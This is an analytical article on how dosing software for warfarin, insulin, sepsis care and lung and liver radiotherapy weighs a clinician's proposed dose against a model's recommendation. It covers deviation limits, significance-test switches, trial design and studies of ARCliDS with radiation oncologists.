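Suppose the right dose and the model's dose are both 20 units, but the clinician typed 200. A 10% limit allows anything from 180 to 220, so the clipped rule recommends 180 and the patient receives nine times the right dose. The bound still holds, because it only compares the final dose with the clinician's dose, h, and 180 is no worse than 200.

Such errors do happen. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* examined 21 error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit. Eleven had an identifiable mechanism, and six of those were decimal errors. Five of the six led to ten times the intended infusion rate. In one, norepinephrine was prescribed at 0.03 ml an hour and the pump was set to 0.3. *Reducing number entry errors* reports that on many devices, any key other than a digit or decimal point ends the entry, so someone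 who means to type 125 but hits one of those keys after the 2 will enter 12.

Clipping also hides the size of the gap between h and m, which could have revealed the error. If h is 20, the recommendation is 22 whether m is 22 or 220. A clinician who typed 200 and sees 180 may take it as confirmation that the dose is about right. Software that clips should display m as well, or at least warn when the gap is large. A fixed maximum dose for the drug would also help, because it doesn't depend on what the clinician typed.

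### Averages, penalties and alerts

Clipping is one of several ways to combine the clinician's dose, h, with the model's dose, m. The software could instead take a weighted average of the two. It could choose the dose that minimizes the predicted loss plus a penalty for distance from h. Or it could leave h unchanged and flag it for review when m is very different.

The table compares the methods. The average gives the model's dose a weight of 20%. The penalty version chooses the dose r that minimises (r − m)² + 16|r − h|, where m is the model's dose and h is the clinician's. The alert appears when one of those two doses is more than twice the other. With these settings, the first three methods recommend the same dose when h is 20 and m is 30.

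| | h = 20, m = 22 | h = 20, m = 30 | h = 20, m = 300 | h = 200, m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping at 10% | 22 | 22 | 22 | 180 |
| Weighted average | 20.4 | 22 | 76 | 164 |
| Penalty on distance | 20 | 22 | 292 | 28 |
| Alert | 20 | 20 | second look | second look |

Clipping allows the model's small changes to the clinician's dose in full and limits its large ones, whereas this penalty restrains small changes and allows large ones. The penalty therefore corrects the clinician's typing error almost completely, but it also lets through a tenfold error by the model. No formula based only on the clinician's dose h and the model's dose m can determine which of the two is wrong. Someone has to look at the patient or the chart, and the alert is the only method here that prompts them to do so.

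Alerts are a poor remedy for small, frequent errors, and false alarms can far outnumber real ones. If one order in 1,000 contains a gross error and the alert also appears for 5% of correct orders, about 50 of every 51 alerts are false.

A penalty is most useful when the benefit of changing the dose varies between patients. If the model predicts that harm rises four times as steeply for one patient, the penalty version recommends 28 units instead of 22, while the clipped rule still recommends 22. This adjustment helps only if the predicted harm is on the right scale. The sepsis classifier predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred, and doubling every predicted harm has the same effect as halving the penalty.

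Averaging the clinician's dose with the model's works best when their errors are independent and of known size. If neither dose is systematically too high or too low, and the typical error (standard deviation) is 4 units for the clinician and 3 for the model, the best weight on the model is 4² / (4² + 3²), or 64%. The weighted average then has a typical error of 2.4 units, smaller than that of either dose alone.

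Combining the two doses loses its advantage if the clinician and the model tend to err together. With a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, the best weight on the model is 100%, and the clinician's dose adds nothing. In the extreme case, both rely on the same wrong entry. If a 60 kg patient's weight is charted as 90 kg, both may choose 30 units when 20 was right. Clipping, averaging and the penalty all return 30, and no alert fires because the doses agree.

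In one version of Li and colleagues' rule, the software may move a fixed share of the way from a trusted action to the model's, which amounts to a weighted average of the two. They proved that no fixed share avoids a trade-off, because a larger share brings the result closer to the best possible when the model is perfect but weakens the guarantee when it is not.

An improved method lets the limit depend on the model's record. The model predicts future outcomes, and the limit shrinks as observed outcomes turn out worse than predicted. A warfarin program using this method would have less room to change the clinician's dose after repeatedly predicting better INRs than blood tests showed. The method's guarantee assumes that the effects of one deviation fade over time, and it becomes tight only over many decisions, so it would offer little to a patient permanently injured by a single overdose.

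### Units, percentages and the amount of evidence

A fixed limit of 2 units allows a 10% change to a 20-unit dose but a 50% change to a 4-unit dose. A percentage limit scales with the dose, which makes sense for patients who need very different amounts. But it also allows the largest absolute changes to the largest doses, including those that are large by mistake. And if the clinician proposes zero, a percentage limit prevents the software from ever starting the drug. A designer can avoid these problems by combining a percentage limit with a maximum number of units, and by treating the decision to start a drug separately.

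Neither kind of limit takes account of how much is known about the new dose. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed copying past practice wherever the records are too thin and optimising freely elsewhere. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this sharp division with a gradual one:

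$$\sum_a e(x,a)\,|\pi(a|x)-\pi_b(a|x)|\le\epsilon$$

Here x is the patient's condition and a is a possible dose. Past practice gave that dose with probability π_b, and the new rule gives it with probability π. The error bound e is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. If 400 similar patients received 22 units and 25 received 30, raising the probability of 30 units by one percentage point uses four times as much of the allowance ε as raising the probability of 22 units by the same amount.

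Their theorem applies to a new rule that meets this limit and is at least as good as past practice according to the model fitted to the records. With a chosen level of confidence, such a rule can be worse than past practice by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where V_max is the largest possible total reward and γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before it.

The guarantee requires a tight limit on how far the software may deviate. With 100 kinds of patient, five doses and 400 records for each combination (200,000 in all), e is about 0.22 when γ is 0.9 and the confidence level is 95%. Limiting the possible loss to 5% of V_max then requires an ε of 0.005, which lets the software change the dose of only about one patient in 90. A looser limit might also be safe, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that the loss stays within 5% of V_max.

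The researchers tested the method on a gridworld and a navigation task, not on patients. In medicine, past practice is rarely written down as a set of probabilities. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* that similar guarantees hold when the software estimates those probabilities from the records. These guarantees still compare the new rule with average past practice, and an individual patient's doctor may have a better plan than the average. The error bound also covers chance but not confounding, so misleading records would loosen the limit as much as the same number of good ones.

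The user still has to choose ε or b. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) object that users know how much risk they will accept, but existing methods require a distance or a penalty weight. Their method starts from the accepted risk, such as a 5% chance of breaking a safety rule, and uses data from a policy already known to be safe to calculate how far the new policy may depart from it. It limits the ratio of the new policy's probability of giving a dose to the safe policy's probability of giving the same dose. With a limit of 3, the software could give a dose to at most 30% of similar patients if doctors had given it to 10%, and could never give a dose that doctors had not used.

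This is a more natural question to ask a hospital than "how many units?". But the guarantee applies to the average risk, so unlike the clipped rule, it doesn't cap the harm to any one patient. The experiments were in medical question answering, active learning and molecular design, not dosing.

### Limiting the loss instead of the dose

Another approach lets the software try doses far from the clinician's, provided patients as a group don't lose too much. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) studied this for a program that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average results. At every point, the program's total expected reward must be at least a fraction 1 − α of what always choosing the default would have produced.

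If the standard dose succeeds in half of patients and α is 10%, each patient on the standard dose adds 0.05 of a success to the program's allowance. An unknown dose might never work, so trying it on one patient could use up 0.45. The program must therefore treat nine patients with the standard dose before it can try the unknown dose on one.

The theorem also quantifies the loss that the constraint adds compared with always choosing the best option. This added loss grows in proportion to 1/α, so halving the tolerated loss roughly doubles it. Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

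*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) extends this approach to a default whose own results are uncertain. Old records can improve the program's estimates, but they don't add to its allowance for risk, so good results in past patients can't offset risks to new ones.

Even so, the guarantee covers only a running total, so the tenth patient may do very badly as long as the first nine did well enough. A company experimenting with its website, the example Wu and colleagues used, can accept that, but a doctor has a duty to each patient. A limit on the total would therefore need to be combined with a limit on each dose.

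### Small changes add up

Many patients receive a drug every day, and the designer must decide which dose each day's limit is measured from. If it is always the original 20 units, a 10% limit never allows more than 22. If it is the previous dose, the software can recommend 22, then 24.2, then 26.6. By the eighth change it can reach 42.9 units, and by the twenty-fifth more than ten times the original dose. After n changes of at most b units each, the bound on harm grows from L × b to n × L × b.

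A moving limit, which restricts each change relative to the previous policy, mostly delays reaching the model's preferred dose. Nadjahi and colleagues note that when methods with such a limit learn from a fixed set of records, they end at the same solution as an optimiser with no limit. Similarly, *On the Convergence of Policy in Unregularized Policy Mirror Descent* (2022) shows that the process still reaches an optimal policy in a finite number of steps under many ways of penalising distance from the previous policy.

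Delay can be valuable when a blood test can reveal a problem before the next change, as with warfarin. If the damage takes months to appear, as it can with radiation, the dose may have drifted a long way before anyone has a reason to stop.

The drift can also occur when each limit is set around the clinician's proposal, because a busy doctor may copy yesterday's final dose as today's proposal, and the limit then moves with it. A designer could cap the drift by adding a second, wider limit around the dose from the last full review. With limits of 10% a day and 30% overall, a patient whose dose was 20 units at that review could not receive more than 26 until the next one.

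### Smaller differences need larger trials

A tight limit makes the new doses resemble the old ones, so a trial has less to detect. For an outcome such as the percentage of time in the therapeutic range, the usual formula for the number of patients in each arm is

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation, Δ is the true difference, and the constants correspond to a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. With a standard deviation of 12 points, detecting a difference of 6 points takes about 63 patients per arm, and detecting 3 points takes about 251. The *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* states the general rule that halving the difference quadruples the sample.

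Halving the deviation limit b can reduce the benefit by less than half. In the squared-error example, lowering b from 20% to 10% reduced the gain from 64 to 36. Detecting the smaller gain would require about three times as many patients.

Patients whose dose doesn't change dilute the result further. French, Joo and colleagues (2010), in *Statistical design of personalized medicine interventions*, calculated this effect for COAG, a trial that compared warfarin doses calculated with and without genetic information. They assumed that 40% of patients would get essentially the same dose either way and that the others would gain 9.15 points of time in range. The difference across the whole trial would then be 5.49 points. With 1,238 patients, the trial would have a 93% chance of detecting it. If only 70% of the patients expected to benefit got a different dose, the difference would fall to 3.84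 points and the chance of detecting it to 65%.

Similar doses in both arms of a trial can dilute a measurable benefit, which researchers can check for by looking at patients whose predicted doses differed, as the COAG trial did. *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing* (Kimmel, French and colleagues, 2013) reported 45.2% of time in range with genetic information and 45.4% without it. There was no significant difference even among patients whose two predicted doses were at least 1 mg a day apart, so similar doses can't be the whole explanation. The overall result also averaged over a difference between groups. Black patients spent 8.3 percentage points less time in range with genetic dosing, while other patients spent 2.8 points more, a gain that was not statistically significant.

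Investigators can also avoid some of the dilution by choosing whom to randomise. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, describe a design that gives everyone two tests and randomises only the people whose results disagree. A trial of dosing software would record the clinician's own dose, h, and the software's recommendation for every patient, then randomise those with a meaningful gap between the two. If 40% of patients have no gap and the rest gain 6 points, a trial of everyone needs about 174 patients per arm. The selective design needs 63 per arm, which requires screening about 105 per arm. This design can't help when a tight limit makes every gap small.

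### Non-inferiority through similarity

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Suppose one unit of dose changes time in range by at most 1 point, the deviation limit is 2 units and the margin is 5 points. The software can then lower time in range by at most 2 points, so it is non-inferior whatever the model recommends. Even a model that recommended doses at random would pass a large enough trial. Software can also pass because doctors override most of its recommendations, which matters in any trial where a doctor confirms the dose, such as the 2025 insulin trial.

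Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, describe how easily a trial can lead to an inferior treatment being declared non-inferior when its arms receive similar treatment. If 10% of participants receive the other arm's treatment, the chance of this error can rise from 2.5% to between 8 and 10%. In one of their examples, a trial of reduced doses for rheumatoid arthritis, 37% of patients in the reduced-dose arm stayed on continuous treatment because their disease was poorly controlled, and 15% of the other arm had their doses reduced. The investigators concluded that dose reduction was non-inferior.

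Morgan, White and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the Estimands Framework to Non‐Inferiority Trials*, argue that similarity between the arms threatens a trial's validity when it comes from events that would not occur in routine practice. By that standard, a 10% limit that stays in the product is part of the treatment, and the finding that patients do no worse is valid. However, that finding applies to the software with its limit, not to the model without it, so the trial would no longer cover the product if the manufacturer widened the limit to 30%. Overrides are harder to classify, because doctors may reject more recommendations while the software is unproven than they will afterwards.

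Performance can drift across repeated non-inferiority trials, just as doses can. In what Mo and colleagues call "biocreep," each new treatment is slightly worse than the last but close enough to pass, and it then becomes the standard for the next trial. Dosing software is especially prone to this because developers update it often. Three successive versions could each lose 4 points of time in range and pass with a 5-point margin, leaving patients 12 points worse off in total. Testing each version against clinicians working without the software, instead of against the previous version, would reveal the decline.

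## Radiotherapy: a statistical test between the physician's dose and the model's

*Precision Radiotherapy via Information Integration of Expert Human Knowledge and AI Recommendation* (Sun, Niraula and colleagues, 2022) describes a design for lung cancer in which the physician's dose is the default. The model's dose replaces it only if the software predicts a significantly better result. Unlike a deviation limit, this test does not restrict how far the recommendation may move from the physician's dose.

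### One open decision after four weeks

Doctors measure radiation in grays (Gy) and divide a course of treatment into daily sessions called fractions. A typical course for non-small cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer, is 60 Gy in 30 fractions over six weeks, according to *Quantum deep reinforcement learning for clinical decision support in oncology* (Niraula, Jamaluddin and colleagues, 2021).

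Sun and colleagues used records from a trial that divided treatment into three stages. The physicians gave 2 Gy per fraction in the first two stages, then chose the dose per fraction for the third after seeing how each patient had responded. If the last two weeks contain ten fractions, raising the dose per fraction from 2 to 3 Gy in those weeks adds 10 Gy to the total.

The software predicts two outcomes, local control and radiation pneumonitis. Local control means the tumour does not grow back where it was treated. Radiation pneumonitis is lung inflammation caused by the treatment, and the researchers counted cases of grade 2 or higher, which usually need medical care. More radiation makes both outcomes more likely.

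The data covered 67 patients, of whom 47 had local control and 16 had pneumonitis. No software advised their physicians, so the dose each patient received serves as the clinician's proposal, h. A selection procedure kept 12 of the 250 variables: four immune signalling proteins, three features of the tumour scans, three genetic variants, and the radiation absorbed by the tumour and by the lungs. The researchers capped every variable at its 70th percentile to remove extreme values, so the model treats the 20 or so largest tumours as the same size.

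### One number for tumour control and lung damage

To compare two doses, the software combines the probability of local control, P_LC, and the probability of pneumonitis, P_RP, into a single reward:

$$R=3.281-10\left[(1-P_{LC})^8+\left(\frac{P_{RP}}{0.57}\right)^8\right]^{1/8}$$

The first term inside the brackets is the risk that treatment fails to control the tumour, and the second is the risk of pneumonitis. Because of the eighth power, the result depends mostly on the larger term. Dividing by 0.57 makes a 17.2% risk of pneumonitis count about as much as a 30% risk of failing to control the tumour. The reward is zero at those values, which match the 2021 study's targets of local control above 70% and pneumonitis below 17.2%.

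From that point, cutting the risk of pneumonitis to 10% raises the reward to 0.28, and eliminating it adds almost nothing more. Also raising local control from 70% to 80% brings the reward to 1.20. Because lowering an already low risk of pneumonitis adds so little to the reward, the software will search for better tumour control instead.

*The Role of Machine Learning in Knowledge-Based Response-Adapted Radiotherapy* (Tseng, Luo and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier reward with a sharp cut-off. With local control at 70%, the reward was about 0.60 at a pneumonitis risk of 17.1% and zero at 17.3%. The smooth version prevents such a small difference from deciding the dose.

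### From a prediction to a test

A neural network gives a single prediction with no measure of its reliability. Sun and colleagues therefore added Gaussian processes, which fit a curve and estimate the uncertainty at each point. A Gaussian process assumes that similar cases have similar results. Here, the correlation between two cases that differ only in dose is exp(−βd²), where d is the difference in dose and the researchers fit β to the data. If β is 1, the correlation is 0.37 for cases one unit apart and 0.02 for cases two units apart. Predictions are therefore fairly precise near doses that similar patients received and uncertain elsewhere.

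The comparison works as follows:

1. The neural network predicts the patient's condition at the end of treatment for a given dose. The researchers trained it partly on artificial records, because 67 patients were too few.
2. A Gaussian process corrects the network's prediction and estimates the remaining uncertainty.
3. Two more Gaussian processes turn the predicted condition into probabilities of local control and pneumonitis. Their uncertainty includes the uncertainty from step 2.
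4. The software draws many random values of both probabilities and calculates the reward for each draw. It does this once for the physician's dose, h, and once for the model's dose, m.
5. A t-test compares the two sets of rewards. If the rewards for m are significantly higher, with p below 0.05, the software recommends m. Otherwise it recommends h.

The paper illustrates this with two patients. For the first, the model's dose was higher than the physician's, with better predicted local control and a similar risk of pneumonitis. The p-value was 0, so the software chose the model's dose. For the second, the predicted effect of the model's dose was very uncertain, and the researchers recommended keeping the physician's.

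The software selected the model's dose over the physician's for 35 of the 67 patients. This count comes from the model itself, since nobody received the alternative dose. About half of the 67 had local control without pneumonitis on the dose their physician chose. Sun and colleagues don't report whether the 35 were mainly patients whose treatment had failed, which would have been useful to know.

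### More simulations produce a smaller p-value

In a clinical trial, each extra patient provides new information about the treatment. In this test, the sample consists of random draws from a model that has already been fitted, and a computer can produce as many as the user likes. With N draws for each dose, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar R_m-\bar R_h}{\sqrt{(\sigma_m^2+\sigma_h^2)/N}}$$

where the numerator is the difference between the average rewards and each σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for one dose. Suppose the model's dose is better by 0.1 on average and both standard deviations are 1. This is a tiny advantage: a random draw for m beats a random draw for h only 53% of the time. The typical results would be:

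| Draws per dose | t | p-value | Recommended dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.24 | Physician's |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.01 | Model's |
| 10,000 | 7.1 | Below 0.000001 | Model's |

The patient, the data and the model are the same in every row. With enough draws, the test picks the dose with the higher average reward, however small the difference. Sun and colleagues do not report how many draws they used, so neither their threshold of 0.05 nor the p-value of 0 for the first patient has a clear meaning.

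This problem is well known among people who build simulations. White, Rassweiler and colleagues wrote a paper about it, *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*. *Theoretical evidence that root penetration ability interacts with soil compaction regimes*, a simulation study of plant roots, does not use such tests, partly because sample size in a simulation is "somewhat arbitrary".

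A better rule would switch only if the model's dose wins in at least, say, 95% of draws. More draws would measure the model's share of wins more precisely without pushing it towards 100%. In the example, it would stay near 53%, so the physician's dose would stand. Each comparison should also use the same assumptions about the patient for both doses. If the model underestimates how sensitive someone's lungs are, it probably does so at both 2 Gy and 3 Gy, so much of the error cancels out when the two are compared.

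### The same model chooses the dose and judges it

The model's dose is the one with the highest predicted reward, and the test uses the same fitted model to compare it with the physician's. This biases the comparison towards the model's dose, as it did in the sepsis program's evaluation, and the t-test does not correct for this bias.

The researchers could have chosen the dose with a model fitted to half of the patients and judged it with a model fitted to the other half. But each half would have had only about eight cases of pneumonitis.

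Given this bias, it is surprising that the model's dose didn't win more often. If it had the highest average reward in the simulations, then with enough draws it would win for nearly every patient whose two doses differed. It may have won less often because the formula for choosing m uses a single best prediction, whereas the test averages over uncertain ones. The reward penalises some kinds of uncertainty. With local control fixed at 70%, a known 17.2% risk of pneumonitis gives a reward of zero, but an even chance that the risk is 7.2% or 27.2% gives an average reward of −0.6. An uncertain dose can therefore lose to a familiar one even when its best prediction is better. This protection doesn't depend on the number of draws.

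The test depends on good predictions, and those for pneumonitis look poor. The paper measures them by cross-entropy, which rises as the predicted probabilities move away from the actual outcomes. Adding the Gaussian process lowered the cross-entropy for pneumonitis from 52.2 to 44.8. But on the usual definition, with natural logarithms summed over the patients, predicting the overall pneumonitis rate of 24% for every patient would score 36.8. The model seems to do worse than a guess that ignores both the patient and the dose. It does better on local control, scoring 33.6 against 40.8 for the same kind of guess.

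The likely cause is that the outcome model starts at 50% for every patient and departs from that only as far as the data support. Far from any recorded case, both predictions return to 50%, which gives a reward of about −5.5. This low reward discourages large jumps to unfamiliar doses, but only as a side effect of an arbitrary starting point. The stated uncertainty is also limited. Even with no relevant data, the two-standard-deviation range for pneumonitis is only 25% to 75%.

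### A switch compared with a limit

Suppose the physician proposes 2 Gy per fraction and the model's dose is 3.5 Gy. The software recommends 2 Gy if p is 0.051 and 3.5 Gy if p is 0.049. Over ten fractions the difference is 15 Gy, and a slightly different blood test result could be enough to cause it. The clipped rule with a limit of 0.5 Gy would recommend 2.5 Gy in both cases.

The clipped rule limits the size of a mistake but moves the dose even when the evidence is weak. The switch is meant to keep the physician's dose in that case, but it doesn't limit the harm when the model is confidently wrong. The switch handles a physician's typing error better because it can discard the entry completely, whereas the clipped rule has to stay within 0.5 Gy of it.

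A designer could combine a limit with the test by limiting the change to 0.5 Gy and then testing 2.5 Gy against the physician's 2 Gy. The software would have to test the limited dose, because evidence that 3.5 Gy is better than 2 Gy doesn't establish that 2.5 Gy is.

### Using the gap to teach physicians

Sun and colleagues also wanted physicians to learn from the comparison. They fitted another Gaussian process to the difference between the two doses, m − h, using the radiation absorbed by the tumour and by the lungs as inputs. They say these two variables mainly guide physicians' decisions. The resulting map shows how much physicians might add to or subtract from their dose for a given patient.

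The map implies that physicians were too cautious overall. Its doses are higher when the tumour has absorbed relatively little radiation and lower when it has absorbed a lot. But the researchers built it only from patients for whom the model's dose had passed the test, which exaggerates the correction a typical patient needs. If those 35 patients needed an extra 0.6 Gy per fraction on average and the other 32 needed no change, the average for everyone would be about 0.3 Gy. A physician who applied the map to all patients would give many of them too much radiation.

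Teaching would also weaken the safeguard. As physicians learned to propose doses closer to the model's, the two doses would agree more often, whether or not the model was right. The physician's dose is most useful as a default when the physician chooses it independently of the model.

### What the group did next

Niraula, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making*, developed a successor called ARCliDS, using the same 67 lung patients and 71 patients with liver cancer. A simpler network had made the physically implausible prediction that more radiation would not always increase the chances of tumour control and side effects, so they forced both probabilities to rise with the dose. For lung cancer, the typical difference between the software's doses and the physicians' then fell from 0.97 to 0.61 Gy per fraction.

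The 2022 formulas have no such constraint. If random variation in the data made pneumonitis seem less likely at a high dose, the model's dose could pass the test because of an effect that doesn't exist.

The new software also uses a simpler reward, P_LC × (1 − P_RP), with bonuses for reaching set targets. The choice of reward can change which dose is preferred. Suppose a higher dose would raise local control from 60% to 65% and pneumonitis from 10% to 20%. The 2022 reward rises from −0.72 to −0.54, but the simpler reward falls from 0.54 to 0.52, and the bonus is the same for both doses.

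ARCliDS shows physicians a recommended dose and the predicted outcomes for a range of doses, rather than the result of a significance test. It estimates uncertainty by training five copies of the model and comparing their results. For the recommended dose, it reports the standard error of the mean, which tends to shrink as developers train more copies. A small standard error may therefore be weak evidence that the dose suits the patient, much like a small p-value from a large number of draws.

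Nobody knows the best dose for these patients, so the group scored each recommendation against the patient's actual outcome. If the tumour was not controlled and there was no pneumonitis, the group counted a dose higher than the physician's as good. If there was pneumonitis, it counted a lower dose as good. If the treatment had succeeded, it counted a dose close to the physician's as good and any other dose as unsure.

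The 2021 study used this scoring on 174 patients from a separate multi-centre trial. Of the software's recommendations, 41 to 45% were good, compared with 26% of the physicians' doses. This comparison is unfair to the physicians, because their dose counts as bad whenever the treatment failed, while the software gets credit for any sufficient change in the right direction, even if it goes much too far. A program that added or subtracted 0.2 Gy with equal probability would score 63% on average.

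ARCliDS did better than chance on lung cancer, where 74% of its recommendations for patients whose treatment had failed moved the dose in the right direction. However, its outcome model was trained on data from those same patients. For liver cancer the figure was only 30%, though very few of those treatments had failed.

Several of the developers of ARCliDS work at the Moffitt cancer centre, whose page *21MB059 Adaptive Radiotherapy* describes an alpha version of the software. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) tried the software with radiation oncologists, one of whom objected that several trials had found no benefit from raising the dose in lung cancer.

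## Radiation oncologists' doses before and after seeing the model's

The radiotherapy studies described so far compared the software's doses with doses physicians had already given. In their 2025 experiment, Niraula and colleagues asked clinicians to propose a dose (h) for each case, showed them the dose ARCliDS recommended (m), and asked them to choose again. The second dose serves here as the final dose, although no patient received it.

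### Two doses for each patient

The outcome model in ARCliDS predicts the tumour control probability (TCP) and the normal tissue complication probability (NTCP) at each dose, and a second network picks a dose. The complication is pneumonitis for lung cancer and a marked loss of liver function for liver cancer.

Thirteen clinicians from two US cancer centres completed the experiment. Nine evaluated the same eight lung cancer patients and eight evaluated the same nine liver cancer patients, which gives 72 evaluations for each cancer. Four clinicians evaluated both groups. Only one of the nine lung evaluators specialised in lung cancer, and five were residents (doctors still in specialist training), according to a list in the preprint by Niraula and colleagues.

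For each lung patient, the clinician saw the scans, treatment plan and medical details after 20 of the 30 fractions, and chose a dose from 1.5 to 4 Gy per fraction for the last ten. Liver patients receive five fractions, with a month's break after the third, and the clinician chose a dose from 1 to 15 Gy for each of the last two. The standard doses per fraction are 2 Gy for lung and 10 Gy for liver. Clinicians also rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

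The next page showed the recommended dose, the predicted outcomes across the whole range of doses, and graphs comparing the patient with others. The clinician then entered a dose and a confidence rating again. Clinicians could not revise their first dose (h) after seeing the model's (m), so h is independent of m.

The doses were for real patients whose treatment had finished long before, so a bad choice could not hurt anyone. Niraula and colleagues cite an earlier study in which medical professionals were more conservative with current patients than with old records. They also drew the patients from the data used to train ARCliDS, and expect its predictions to be worse for new patients.

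### About half of the doses changed

Clinicians changed 41 of the 72 lung doses (57%) and 34 of the 72 liver doses (47%). A clinician who changed a dose did not necessarily adopt the model's, so these percentages are not acceptance rates. For lung cancer, some clinicians changed every dose and two changed none. For liver cancer, the share of doses each clinician changed ranged from 22% to 67%.

Most tests showed no significant difference between the average first and second doses. The model may still have influenced clinicians, because if one adds 0.5 Gy and another subtracts 0.5 Gy, the average stays the same.

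The US National Cancer Institute (NCI), which partly funded the work, reports in *Will Experts Use Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Making Cancer Treatment Decisions?* that clinicians were more likely to change their doses for lung cancer than for liver cancer. But a gap of seven decisions out of 72 could easily be due to chance, and the two groups were mostly different people.

Clinicians tended to change their dose more when the model's dose was further from their own. The correlation between the change in dose and the original gap, m − h, was 0.53 for lung and 0.60 for liver. Most changes were towards the model's dose.

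Part of this correlation is arithmetic. The change and the gap are both measured from the same first dose, so an unusually low first dose makes both of them larger. Suppose clinicians ignored the model and simply gave a slightly different answer the second time. If their two answers have a correlation of ρ, and the model's doses vary as much as theirs but are unrelated to them, the change and the gap will still have a correlation of

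$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho}}{2}$$

The clinicians' first and second doses had a correlation of 0.61 for lung and 0.77 for liver, so this effect alone would produce correlations of about 0.31 and 0.24. The observed correlations of 0.53 and 0.60 are well above that, which suggests that the software influenced the doses, but less than those figures imply. A control group that entered each dose twice without seeing any output would have shown how much the software influenced the doses and how many of the 75 changes were ordinary second thoughts.

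### Trust did not always lead to a change

Clinicians whose second dose was closer to the model's also reported more trust in that recommendation, with correlations of 0.59 for lung and 0.70 for liver. These correlations are limited evidence that trust explains the closer doses, because the trust score partly measures agreement. Clinicians got two of its five possible points by ticking "agree" for the recommended dose range.

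The two lung evaluators who never changed a dose show how far stated trust and behaviour can differ. One, a prostate specialist with 21 years' experience, gave the software full marks for trust on all eight patients. This doctor's own doses may already have been close to the model's, or the doctor may have found the recommendations reasonable but not worth adopting. The other was the resident who objected that trials had found no benefit from raising the dose in lung cancer. This resident did change two liver doses, one of them from 7 to 4 Gy when the model's dose was 4.2, so the objection was to a particular treatment rather than to software in general.

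Clinicians were more confident in doses close to the standard one, but the evidence for this comes mainly from liver cancer. The correlation between confidence and closeness to the standard dose for liver cancer was 0.32 before clinicians saw the model's dose and 0.48 afterwards. For lung cancer it was 0.15 before and 0.09 afterwards, and neither figure was statistically significant. Leaving out the two evaluators who never changed their doses raised the lung cancer correlation after seeing the model's dose to 0.29.

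### Clinicians agreed slightly more with one another

Before seeing the model's dose, clinicians disagreed a great deal about the same patients. Niraula and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in doses that comes from differences between patients. It would be 1 if every clinician gave each patient the same dose, and close to 0 if the dose depended almost entirely on which clinician the patient happened to see. These are the values for a single clinician's dose, with 95% confidence intervals:

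| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.10 (−0.003 to 0.43) | 0.20 (0.04 to 0.58) |
| Liver | 0.12 (0.004 to 0.43) | 0.20 (0.05 to 0.54) |

Both values rose, but their intervals overlap almost completely, and about 80% of the variation was still unrelated to the patient. The paper also reports much higher values after assistance, 0.69 for lung and 0.66 for liver, but these are for the average dose of the whole group of clinicians, and a patient normally gets the dose chosen by one.

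More agreement would not prove that the doses were better. If every clinician copied a wrong recommendation, the intraclass correlation would be 1. The correlation can also rise when clinicians remain just as far apart in grays, if the software leads them all to vary the dose more between patients.

### The software marked its own advice

The patients' records can't show whether the second doses would have been better, so the researchers scored each dose with the basic ARCliDS reward, TCP × (1 − NTCP). If tumour control and complications are independent, this is the predicted chance of tumour control without complications. A dose with a TCP of 70% and an NTCP of 20% scores 0.56.

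Among the doses that clinicians changed, the average score rose by 0.0011 for lung cancer and 0.0059 for liver cancer. That is about one extra success per 1,000 lung patients and six per 1,000 liver patients. The median change was −0.0011 for lung, so at least half of the changes to lung doses made the score worse, and +0.0034 for liver. Niraula and colleagues interpret the results as an overall improvement because the gains included a few large ones. For lung cancer, the average gain is only slightly larger than its standard error, even if all 41 changes are independent.

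Even these small gains were not measured independently, because ARCliDS supplied both probabilities. The clinicians could see the same predictions when they chose the second dose, so anyone who followed the graph would tend to score better, whether or not the graph was right.

The software did not always recommend the best dose on its own graph. For one lung patient it recommended 3 Gy, with a TCP of 66.9% and an NTCP of 63.4%, which its formula scores at 0.245. A resident read values of 65% and 61% off the graph for 2.2 Gy and chose that dose instead, which scores higher, at 0.254. This can happen because the network that picks the dose only approximates the best choice. Four remarks from lung evaluators questioned how the recommendation fitted the predicted outcomes. Clinicians could catch such inconsistencies because the software displayed the whole range of outcomes and not just a recommended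 dose.

### The oesophagus and the missing failures

The clinicians' written remarks suggest that they refused some recommendations because of information the model lacked. Before seeing any recommendation for lung cancer, they most often mentioned the risk to nearby organs, above all the oesophagus, which runs close to many lung tumours. The lung specialist kept to 2 Gy for several patients for this reason. ARCliDS predicts pneumonitis but not damage to the oesophagus, so a dose that protects the oesophagus scores no higher for doing so. This is a practical reason to record h, because the doctor's dose can reflect a danger that is missing from the software's inputs.

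According to Niraula and colleagues, only one liver cancer patient in the training data had a tumour that was not controlled. A model can learn very little about failure from one case, and this one predicted a high tumour control probability (TCP) for almost everyone, with little change by dose. A lower dose therefore seemed to reduce complications with almost no loss of tumour control. One clinician remarked that, since the TCP was nearly the same at every dose, skipping the last two fractions should be an option.

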